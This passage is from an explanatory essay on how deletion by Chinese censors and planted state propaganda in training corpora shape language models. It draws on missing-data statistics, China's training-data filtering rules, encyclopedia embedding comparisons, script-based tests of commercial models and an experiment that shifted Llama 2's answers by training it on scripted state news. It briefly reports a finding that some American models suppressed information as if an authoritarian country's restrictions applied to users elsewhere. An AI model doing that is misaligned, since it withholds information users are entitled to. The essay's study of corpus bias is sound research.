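| The government planted 1,800 uncritical documents | 800 | 200 | 80% |

Infinitely many other sets of original documents could have produced this corpus. For any deletion rates below 100%, dividing the number of surviving documents of each type by their chance of survival gives one such set, so d cannot be determined from q alone. If censors deleted every document of some type, there could have been any number of them originally.

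A developer can choose between the histories only with outside evidence about p, such as the Twitter messages that Bamman and colleagues compared with Weibo. A reply without the post it answered is also a clue, but only because people rarely reply to nothing. Similar wording may likewise show that articles were planted, because writers working independently don't usually choose the same adjectives.

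### Missing data in statistics

Survey researchers and medical statisticians have a similar problem, because people skip questions and drop out of trials. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to go missing. That depends on which of three classes the missing data belong to.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines data as "missing completely at random" if every case has the same chance of being missing. For example, if a disk failure destroys a random tenth of the posts on a town's forum, the remaining posts are a fair sample of the original ones.

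The second class is confusingly named "missing at random". Here, the chance that data is missing can depend on information the analyst still has, but not otherwise on the missing content. Suppose the town has two forums of known size, and one lost a random half of its posts when it moved to a new server. The losses are uneven, but an analyst who knows which forum each post came from can correct for them by counting each remaining post from the damaged forum twice.

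Censorship usually belongs to the third class, "missing not at random", because what a post says affects its chance of being missing even after allowing for everything the analyst can see. To correct for the missing posts, the analyst needs a model of the censor's behaviour.

The surviving data cannot show whether that model is right. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for every missing-not-at-random model, there is a missing-at-random model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models differ only in their predictions about the missing data.

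For example, suppose a researcher follows 200 residents who all complained about the factory in the first week. In the second week, she can read posts from 100 of them, and 20 of those posts complain again. The other 100 show only a removal notice. If censors removed posts regardless of content, about 20 of the hidden posts were also complaints, for a total of about 40. If they removed only complaints, the total is 120. What she can see is consistent with either total.

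To prove the general case, Molenberghs and colleagues split a fitted model into two parts. One covers the visible data and the pattern of what is missing, and the other covers the missing values given the visible ones. The second part can't be tested against the data, so they replace it with one that satisfies the missing-at-random condition. In a two-round survey, this means assuming that people who dropped out would have answered the second round like those who stayed and had given the same first answer. The new model fits the data exactly as well as the original because the first part is unchanged.

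Molenberghs and colleagues accept that an analyst can draw stronger conclusions by assuming a particular family of models, but the evidence for that family has to come from outside the data. Analysts often try several assumptions instead and see how much the answer changes. In the example, anywhere from 10% to 60% of the second week's posts could have been complaints, depending on how many of the hidden posts were complaints.

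The researcher at least knows that 100 posts are missing. The theorem assumes this knowledge because a survey keeps a row for every person, including those who didn't answer. A corpus normally has no rows for deleted text. Without the removal notices, she would have 100 posts, 20 of them complaints, and no reason to doubt that the complaint rate was 20%.

### What silence is worth

When a corpus contains nothing about a protest in a town, either there was no protest or there was one and no report of it survived. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 towns had a protest, so the chance for any one town is 10% before we check the corpus. Assume for now that nobody makes up reports of protests.

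If 95% of protests leave at least one report in the corpus, only five do not. The silent towns are these five and the 900 that were quiet, so a silent town had a protest with probability 5/905, or about 0.6%. If only 5% of protests leave a report, 95 do not. The probability is then 95/995, or about 9.5%, which is hardly lower than before looking. In general, with a prior probability π and a chance s that an event leaves a report, the probability after silence is

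π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

A reader who assumes that s is 95% when it is really 5% will put the chance of a protest at 0.6% instead of 9.5%, which is about seventeen times too low. A language model could easily make the same mistake, even if it doesn't do anything like this calculation. If most of its text comes from places where journalists report large protests, it will have learned that a large protest leaves a record, and may apply this to a town where it doesn't hold. If asked about the ring road, it might then deny that there was a blockade when it ought to be unsure.

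Deleting posts one at a time rarely produces complete silence about a large event. If each of the residents' 300 posts independently had a 99% chance of being removed, there would still be a 95% chance that at least one survived. A corpus with no trace of a protest that hundreds of people saw therefore suggests another cause, such as a filter that blocked the posts in advance, a sweep for a keyword, or general fear. Small events are easier to erase completely. If only five people posted about a strike and each post independently had an 80% chance of being removed, there would be a one-in-three chance that none survived.

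Insertion causes the opposite problem by making reports less reliable. As long as nobody invents reports, a single report proves that a protest happened. Now suppose that 95% of protests are reported, but somebody plants false reports in half of the 900 towns that had no protest. Then 95 towns have true reports and 450 have false ones, so only 17% of the towns with reports had a protest.

### Readers who know about the censor

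The calculation so far covers reports that go missing by chance. A reader who knows that someone is choosing what to withhold can conclude more. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them. In equilibrium, buyers assume that anything he hides is unfavourable, so he reveals everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

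To see why, suppose sellers' products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and buyers at first assume that a silent seller's product is a 50. Every seller with a product above 50 then does better by revealing its quality. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 reveal theirs too, and so on until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by revealing it. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom's own proof is more direct. A seller can always reveal everything, so he won't let buyers underestimate his product. Rational buyers are right on average, so if they never underestimate quality, they can't overestimate it either.

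Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that each unreported fact is no better than the worst he reported. Readers of a local paper that has room for only ten stories a day could likewise assume that any story left out is no more newsworthy than the least newsworthy one printed.

In Milgrom's unraveling result, buyers assume the worst about whatever a salesman withholds, which requires that they can tell when he is hiding something. Readers of a corpus can't tell, because nobody knows how many documents there should have been. If they could, deletion would be pointless for a censor. Milgrom suggests that one could model concealment by making the number of facts random and impossible for buyers to verify, which would match the position of these readers, but he doesn't pursue it.

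Shadmehr and Bernhardt's *State Censorship* (2015) models a similar situation, in which the media may or may not discover news about a ruler. The ruler can pay to suppress any news they find, and citizens then decide whether to revolt. Citizens who hear nothing become more suspicious, but they can't assume the worst because perhaps nothing happened. As a result, unraveling stops partway, and the ruler censors only news worse than some threshold.

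This suspicion is compatible with the earlier result that silence lowers the chance of a protest. Suppose that 30% of weeks in the factory town bring good news for the mayor, 10% bring bad news and 60% bring nothing. The local paper prints all the good news and none of the bad. A week without news in the paper then has a 10/70, or about 14%, chance of being a bad week, up from 10% before anyone opened the paper. Silence is a bad sign here because it rules out good news. In the example with 1,000 towns, silence could be evidence only against a protest.

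In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, a ruler censors less when the media are strong. If journalists usually find the news, citizens are more suspicious of silence, so the ruler suppresses only the worst news. The ruler would also gain by committing in advance to censor slightly less, because citizens would then be less suspicious of silence. But both results depend on citizens understanding the ruler's motives and having a good idea of how often news occurs.

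People often need another source to notice an omission. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied East Germany in 1989, when many but not all households could receive West German television. They combined 17,551 approval ratings of East German state media with daily data on what the West German news covered. Viewers who could watch both strongly disapproved of the censored state news. This finding also helps explain why governments prefer to hide their censorship.

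Laboratory experiments suggest that people draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple version of the disclosure game. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more.

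Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested something closer to reading a censored corpus. A computer drew six numbers, each from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, and others only if needed to bring the total shown to three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

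Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses high, and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, so the participant should count each as 70, which lowers the estimate to 110. Many people answered 130. For 60% of participants, the most typical response either accounted for the hidden numbers correctly or ignored them completely, with few people in between.

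Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that people often didn't think of the hidden numbers at all. More people ignored them when the arithmetic was harder, even though the hidden numbers were no harder to work out. A short on-screen reminder to think about them cut the neglect by about half. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence from an investment game that people make the same mistake when they learn from others' results.

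Pretraining produces this error because it penalizes a model least for reproducing the visible documents and doesn't reward it for allowing for the missing ones. The training data may still include many documents about censorship in China, and the model could use them if a question brought up the subject, much as Enke's reminder did. But a model can learn that censors delete posts in general without accounting for the possibility that they deleted posts about this particular town.

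### Deleting events and deleting opinions

The effect of deletion on a model's opinions depends on how censors choose what to remove. Split each document into the event it describes, a, and the opinion it expresses about that event, b. If censors delete by event alone, as King and colleagues found for protests in 2011, every opinion about an event has the same chance of survival. The deletion rate therefore cancels out within the event:

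q(b | a) = p(b | a)

Deleting documents about the ring road protest should leave the balance between residents who blame the police and residents who thank them about the same, although a small number of surviving documents could be unrepresentative by chance. Deletion reduces the event's share of the whole corpus. A model trained on what remains should have little information about the protest and get its date or cause wrong, without leaning towards the government.

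If censors delete by opinion, as in the example of the 10,000 documents, a model will lean toward their views even on an event that its training data covers in detail. A single corpus may reflect both deletion by opinion and deletion by event, since later studies found that censors also removed a good deal of criticism unrelated to protests. But officials' instructions to journalists seem to be mostly about events. Shadmehr and Bernhardt cite Tai's (2014) analysis of Chinese government directives to the media between 2007 and 2013, most of which banned reports on particular events.

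Censors who delete posts by subject, regardless of the opinion expressed, can still change the overall balance of opinion. Suppose there are 1,000 posts about protests, 80% of them critical, and 1,000 about food prices, 50% of them critical. Censors delete 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, roughly the rates that King and colleagues found for the most heavily censored events and for food prices. The critical share within each subject stays the same, but the share across both drops from 65% to 55% because the more critical subject lost more posts. Posts about protests also fall from half of the total to 18%. A model trained on the remaining posts would learn that people are somewhat more content than they were and that protests are rare, and it might apply both conclusions to towns where nobody deleted anything.

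The effect of deletion also depends on whether censors exempt official news. If they deleted most of the residents' posts but spared the fifty copies of the story about mediation, the model would lean towards the government even though the censors treated critics and supporters alike. Researchers have since run experiments that avoid this by removing every document on a subject, including official ones.

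When text is deleted and not replaced, a model has no official story to repeat, so it has to answer from what it knows of similar places. Asked about the shoe factory, it might give a plausible description of a typical wage dispute, say that no dispute happened, or admit that it doesn't know. If several models trained on a corpus with deletions all gave the same detailed false account, deletion would be a poor explanation, and it would make sense to look for whoever wrote that account.

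## Does deletion on Chinese platforms show up in language models?

Deletion on Chinese platforms probably shows up in language models, but nobody has measured how much. Some commercial models answer political questions differently in simplified characters, used on the mainland, than in traditional characters, used in Taiwan. Software trained on a censored Chinese encyclopedia also associates democracy with instability more than software trained on Wikipedia does. Deletion could produce both differences, but so could official writing or differences between the people who use each script and write each encyclopedia.

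### From the platform to the corpus

A deleted post can still end up in a corpus if a crawler copies it first. On Weibo in 2012, about 90% of deletions came within a day of posting, while Common Crawl releases roughly one crawl a month. If its crawler visited every post once in a 30-day month, at a random moment, it would have a 1 in 30 chance of catching a post that stayed up for a day. The chance would be about 1 in 600 for a post that lasted 71 minutes, like the earliest ones about the Qidong protest, and 73% for one that lasted 22 days, like those about the corpse factories in Dalian.

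Out of 1,000 deleted posts, the 900 that disappeared within a day would leave at most 30 copies in the crawl. If the other 100 stayed up for ten days on average, they would leave about 33. Both counts must be lower in reality, because Common Crawl covers only part of the web. At least half of the deleted posts that the crawler saved would therefore be posts that censors were slow to find.

A lot of Chinese writing has no public web address. Articles from WeChat's public accounts do, which is how researchers could follow them, but crawlers don't log in to apps, so they can't read a WeChat group chat. If the residents discussed the blockade mainly in a chat for parents at the local school, the corpus would contain none of that discussion even if WeChat blocked nothing. A developer could try to buy text from the companies that run the apps, but Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*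 (2025) reports that Tencent, which owns WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, are reluctant to share their data.

Older Chinese websites are disappearing too. Hot Air puts the Chinese-language share of websites at 4.3% in 2013 and 1.3% more recently. The drop doesn't measure deletion, since a share can also fall when other languages grow, and many people moved from websites to apps. But when a forum from 2005 closes, its arguments about local officials are lost, except for whatever a crawler had already copied. Common Crawl's archive only goes back to 2008.

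Archives outside China preserve a little of what censors delete. China Digital Times, a website based in California, republishes deleted articles, and WeChatscope saves WeChat articles before they are deleted. Crawlers can copy the republished articles, and Chinese censors can't take them down. If the archive labels an article as censored, a model can also learn that censors removed it. But editors choose articles that matter to many readers, so they would be much more likely to save a widely shared essay about the pandemic than a neighbour's post about the ring road.

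Official text reaches the crawl far more easily. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government websites and state media, and found text from 325. The count doesn't show how many pages each site contributed, or whether developers kept those pages in their training data. Still, the town government's account of the blockade could stay online through years of monthly crawls.

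### What Chinese developers have to filter

Developers in China must also remove text from what they collect. In February 2024, National Technical Committee 260, which writes cybersecurity standards, set out detailed rules in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), often called TC260-003. The Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard of the same title (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organizations that helped draft it.

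Under both documents, a developer has to check a random sample from each source before collecting anything. A source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer checks again and applies the same limit, then filters all the remaining data using keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and manual checks.

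"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 types of risk. Many, such as pornography, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, have little to do with politics. But the first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, undermining social stability, and spreading "false and harmful information". An official who disliked a resident's account of the blockade could probably classify it under any of the last three.

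The 5% limit can also remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose the town's forum has 10,000 posts and the developer's checkers treat complaints about the police as illegal. If there are 400 complaints, the forum passes, and the filter should remove only those. If there are 600, the developer has to discard the whole forum, including 9,400 posts about recipes, potholes and second-hand bicycles. The places where people complained most would then be missing from the corpus.

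However, filtered data doesn't have to be completely clean. An assessor reads at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable. Some forbidden text can therefore survive, though a detail that appeared in only five documents might not.

The 2024 document also barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, which seems to exclude Chinese-language Wikipedia. The training-data section of the 2025 standard has no such clause. It lets developers use data from outside the mainland, including from Hong Kong and Taiwan, as long as they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. A Chinese model could therefore learn about a deleted event from a Taiwanese newspaper, if the article passed the filter.

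Developers have to test a model on questions that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Under the 2024 rules, a model could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these questions. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem entirely by having a model refuse to discuss politics. The model has to discuss the political system even after its developer has filtered out text that attacks that system.

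It's hard to tell how strictly companies follow all this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that China can enforce the standard's more stringent measures when companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. CSET also explains, in its introduction to a draft of a companion standard on pretraining data (*Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*), that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A Chinese-built model may therefore reflect a combination of deletion by platforms, filtering by its developer and later suppression.

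Developers outside China also filter training text, though mostly for sex, hate and abuse. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It caught 99% of those mentioning Central Americans, while a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities caught 0.4%. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged, although the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the filters disagreed. A blocklist works much like a censor's keyword sweep, so the text it removes is also missing not at random, even if nobody meant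 to remove a subject.

### Two encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers. A program called Word2Vec adjusts these numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings in the corpus have similar lists, so "purse" ends up closer to "handbag" than to "airplane". With each list treated as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

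Other researchers had already used the same algorithm to train word embeddings on each encyclopedia, with 300 numbers per word, so any consistent difference between the two sets should come from the text. Yang and Roberts also used a third set, trained on text published from 1947 to 2016 in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

They chose ten categories of target words. For most, they started from one word, such as "election", and took the 50 nearest words in each encyclopedia's embeddings. Three native speakers then removed words that were off-topic or too specific, such as the name of Japan's parliament. For historical events and for people the Party denounces, they used names.

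They compared these target words with two lists of descriptive words. The first reflects themes in Party propaganda, with 16 positive words such as "stability" and "prosperity" and 16 negative ones such as "turmoil" and "decline". The second comes from a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words.

A target word's score is its average cosine similarity with the positive words minus its average with the negative words. Suppose "protest" averages 0.10 with the stability words and 0.25 with the turmoil words in one corpus, for a score of −0.15. If the averages in another corpus are 0.12 and 0.17, the score is −0.05, so the first corpus links protest more closely to turmoil. To get an effect size, Yang and Roberts took the difference between the encyclopedias' average scores for a category and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect,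 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

In this table, a negative number means that Baidu Baike's embeddings were less favourable than Wikipedia's:

| Category | Propaganda words | General positive and negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
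| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Eighteen of the twenty differences are in the direction Yang and Roberts predicted, although several are small enough that they could be due to chance. The largest differences concern the Party. Deleting critical articles about the Party would make the remaining ones more favourable on average, but so would Baidu Baike's rule about using government sources.

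The *People's Daily* embeddings make the effect of deletion harder to isolate. They differed from Wikipedia's by amounts similar to Baidu Baike's, for instance by −0.81 for collective action and 1.39 for the Party on the propaganda words. The newspaper consists entirely of official writing rather than censored public posts. If official writing can produce this pattern by itself, finding the pattern in Baidu Baike doesn't show that deletion caused it.

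The results for people the Party denounces look more like the effect of deletion. Baidu Baike's embeddings placed these people closer to turmoil than Wikipedia's did, but on the general list they rated them more favourably, if anything. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike probably has too little text about these people for Word2Vec to learn strong associations. To check, they counted how many pages in each encyclopedia linked to 18 of them. Wikipedia had more links for two-thirds of the 18, although Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries. Deleting text about a dissident without replacing it should leave a model with weak associations for him rather than negative ones.

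Even this category mixes people whom official histories condemn at length, such as Mao's wife Jiang Qing and the other members of the Gang of Four, with dissidents such as Wei Jingsheng, whom they are more likely to omit. An average over both groups combines the effects of insertion and deletion. The link count also has another explanation, because people in Hong Kong and Taiwan write for Wikipedia and would naturally link to their own politicians more often.

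The most thorough deletions don't appear in the results. Word2Vec produces no vector for a word missing from its training text, so Yang and Roberts could compare only words that occurred in both sets of embeddings. They had to drop six target words for this reason. If censors had removed every mention of a person from Baidu Baike, that person's name would have been excluded from the comparison.

Wikipedia also differs from what Baidu Baike would have been without censorship. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that China's 2015 block of Chinese-language Wikipedia reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. After an earlier block in 2005, even users outside the mainland wrote less. Wikipedia therefore lost many mainland contributors, which probably made it more different from Baidu Baike. Yang and Roberts call Wikipedia the closest available approximation to an uncensored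 Baidu Baike but say they can't isolate the effect of censorship.

Yang and Roberts then tested whether the embeddings affected a practical task. They labelled 5,000 Chinese news headlines on general subjects as positive, negative or neutral, and trained programs to predict the labels. The programs differed only in their embeddings. They then tested the programs on about 12,600 headlines containing the target words.

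Overall accuracy was nearly the same, but the errors differed. The best type of program, a small neural network, got 82.8% right with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, programs tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively, and headlines about Party leaders more positively. For example, one program marked a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy negative, while the human labellers and the Wikipedia version marked it positive. On a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, only the Wikipedia version disagreed with the labellers.

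The effect was smaller in the more accurate program. For collective action, with neutral headlines left out, the gap was 0.13 with the simplest method and 0.05 with the neural network. When Yang and Roberts included neutral headlines, the neural network no longer showed a clear difference for any of the four democratic categories, though it still rated headlines about Party leaders more favourably. A program with better training data may rely less on embeddings trained on an encyclopedia. Modern language models also learn from far more text than one encyclopedia, so these results don't show how large the effect would be in them.

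### One question in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues asked commercial language models the same questions in two scripts. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. "Tell me about Taiwan" has the same words in both scripts, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model receives different input. If much of the Simplified text in the model's training data is sanitized, a question in Simplified characters should produce an answer more like sanitized text.

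Their prompts all began "Tell me about". The subjects were 582 keywords that trigger censorship in China, 500 names from a US commission's database of Chinese political prisoners, and 65 political, religious and American topics. For comparison, they used 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They asked each question ten times. The seven models, all since superseded, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, two of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and Meta's Llama 3.2. The researchers left out Chinese-built models, whose developers must deliberately add controls.

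To judge the answers, the researchers built a classifier called CensorshipDetector. They trained it to distinguish 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, which they treated as censored, from articles in Chinese-language Wikipedia, which they treated as uncensored. It classified 99.98% of unseen encyclopedia articles correctly. On news articles, its accuracy was 91%. It labelled 2,803 of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored.

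That accuracy shows that the classifier can recognize something common to Baidu Baike and state media, but not that it can detect deletion. State media and the *New York Times* differ in subjects, style and opinions, and state articles are official writing rather than what remains after censors remove posts. A model trained on a lot of propaganda, but on no text from which posts had been deleted, could easily score as "censored".

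The researchers also measured how opinionated the answers were, how often the models refused, and how closely embeddings trained on the answers linked the subjects to positive and negative adjectives. The table shows how many models gave significantly different results in the two scripts when the prompts were in Chinese:

| Measure | Models that differed on sensitive subjects | Of those, models that also differed on random nouns |
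|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 of 7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Opinionated answers | 4 of 7 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Classifier | 4 of 7 | Llama 3.2 |
| Embeddings of the answers | 3 of 7 | Both Claude models |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show what they call censorship bias, but the results for random nouns make this less certain. If a model's answers about spoons or bridges also differ between scripts, something other than censorship must be causing that difference, such as vocabulary or the amount of training data. The researchers repeated the tests with English prompts that asked for answers in one script or the other. Across both sets, 32 of 56 tests found a difference on sensitive subjects, and 21 of 56 found one on random nouns. Chance alone would produce about three of 56. Small differences were harder to detect among the nouns because there were fewer of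 them than sensitive subjects.

The refusals are weak evidence of deletion. Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, though the researchers counted a difference in either direction as possible bias. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, refused 4,392 times in Traditional and 2,665 times in Simplified. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals. The refusals probably reflect post-training more than what censors removed from the web.

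The best evidence comes from the classifier. With Chinese prompts, it labeled more of GPT-4o's and both Gemini models' answers "censored" in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones on sensitive subjects, but not on random nouns. The Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost none of their Simplified answers labeled censored but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. We would not expect this difference if sanitized Simplified text affected every model in the same way.

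It's also unclear how large the differences are. For most measures, Ahmed and colleagues give p-values but not effect sizes. A p-value indicates how surprising a difference would be if the script had no effect. Each model received up to 11,470 prompts about sensitive subjects in each script, enough that even a minor difference can have a tiny p-value.

In some examples, though, ChatGPT's answers differed sharply between scripts. Asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described their festivals and food and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. Its answers about Tiananmen Square mentioned the 1989 student protests in both scripts, but only the Traditional answer described troops using force and causing many casualties.

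ChatGPT had evidently learned about the crackdown, since it could describe it in Traditional characters. Deletion on mainland platforms hadn't prevented this, but it may have made such descriptions less common in Simplified text, and so less likely in a Simplified answer. Official articles about the square's history and architecture could have had the same effect by making up a larger share of the Simplified text about the square.

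Differences between readers could matter just as much. People in Taiwan and on the mainland would disagree about Taiwan's status even if censors deleted nothing. Random nouns can't control for this, because the two publics presumably agree about everyday objects. A better control would be a political subject that they disagree about but mainland censors leave alone. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that culture and the amount of text in each script might explain some of the differences, and that people around the world use both scripts.

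A model might also suppress information it has learned. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board tested commercial models and found that American ones sometimes behaved as though an authoritarian country's restrictions applied to users elsewhere, which it calls "censorship-by-proxy". A prompt in Simplified characters might trigger suppression if the model treats it as a sign that the user is in China.

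Deletion should have its clearest effect on events that people outside the mainland never wrote about. Thousands of foreign books and articles describe Tiananmen, and Chinese censors can't remove them. Few people in Taiwan would have written about a blockade at a provincial shoe factory, so deleting local residents' posts could leave a model with almost no text about it in any script. The two studies mostly used famous subjects, which deletion is least likely to keep a model from learning about.

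The names of 500 political prisoners are a partial exception, since many of the prisoners are little known. But Ahmed and colleagues counted any answer containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, and excluded refusals from the other tests. The reply "I'm sorry, I have no information about this person" would have counted as a refusal even if the model really had no information.

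### Censors who train on censored text

Chinese platforms use AI to find posts to delete, and these deletions reduce the text available to train it. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People hide their views under repression, so the more a government represses them, the less useful information its training data contains.

Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts, using a Chinese social media company's real model for scoring posts' political sensitivity. According to Farrell's summary in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), giving the model more censored data barely improved its accuracy. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it significantly, because they contained politically dangerous language that people avoid on Chinese platforms. An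 abstract of Yang's paper in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) adds that accuracy fell as earlier censorship increased, and fell further in a crisis, when people say more of what they really think.

This is what one would expect if missing text were the problem. A larger sample of a corpus with text missing gives a more precise picture of that corpus, not of what people would otherwise have written. If propaganda had been the main problem, removing it should have helped, but the improvement came from adding missing text. However, the Twitter posts may also have helped because different people wrote them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of posts that censors deleted from the effect of posts that people were afraid to write. It tested programs that classify posts, which may not make the same mistakes as a model that answers questions.

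Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests that authoritarian governments might use posts from X or Facebook to make up for the dissent missing from their own platforms, but cautions that this has limits. In their 2023 essay, Yang and Roberts warn of the opposite problem, that AI built in democracies inevitably takes in data tainted by repression. Adding text from elsewhere could help developers in democracies too, but a model would learn about the ring road from that text only if someone elsewhere had written about it.

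## What does planted propaganda do to a model?

Training a model on a few thousand passages of government-scripted news can make its answers more favourable to that government. Waight and colleagues showed this in an experiment on a small model and found signs of the same influence in commercial models. Planted text seems to work best on subjects that few other sources cover, so a government that deletes other accounts needs to plant much less of its own.

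### State wording in a public corpus

To search a corpus for state text, Waight and colleagues first combined two collections of articles they could trace to the state. They call the result state-coordinated media. One collection holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers ran these articles. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

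They compared both collections with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. Their software broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and scored how many runs two documents shared, from 0 for none to 1 for identical text. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

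Over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, repeated state wording. The rate was about the same among documents that mentioned football or the weather. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still collect most of this text.

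In their article for general readers, the researchers describe state-produced news as 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares pages on any site that share passages with state media to pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for passages copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the state media matches were 12 times more common. Most of the pages that matched state media shared a section with a state article or used the same standard official phrases about a different event, rather than being reprints.

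### Finishing the state's sentences

Companies don't publish the corpora of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated media in the models' output. A model can often reproduce a passage word for word if it occurred many times in training. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and another 1,000 typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one, allowing for small differences such as punctuation.

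The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and did at least as well on these as on the general phrases. In a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases always continued the same way, compared with 44% of the general phrases, so the formulaic style of official language probably doesn't explain the result.

In another test, which used three-sentence passages, four of the models could continue from memory Xi's condolence message after an airliner caught fire at a Moscow airport. Three could do the same with a report on a 2015 interest-rate cut. Neither text is false. Much state-coordinated media is dull and accurate, and models memorize it because it is repeated in hundreds of places. The test shows that the models had trained on such text, but not that it changed their answers about politics.

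### Adding state news to a model

To find out whether it can, Waight and colleagues trained a model on more of it. They used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights that anyone can download. It had seen very little Chinese text, and so probably almost no Chinese state media. They prepared three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
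- a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, from which they had removed any page that shared much wording with state-coordinated media

They continued pretraining the original model separately on each of the three sets. To save computing power, they trained a small number of extra weights instead of all 13 billion. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. Each example was a passage of at most 512 tokens, so a long article could fill several.

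The researchers gave each copy the same post-training, on 6,706 mostly English instructions, so that it could answer questions. They post-trained the original model the same way so that any difference would come from the added documents.

They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the subject. If the added documents had no effect, each copy would win about half of these comparisons. The copy trained on scripted news won almost 80% after only 6,400 examples.

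All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect and the general web pages the smallest. This table paraphrases the answers to two of the questions after the full 64,000 examples:

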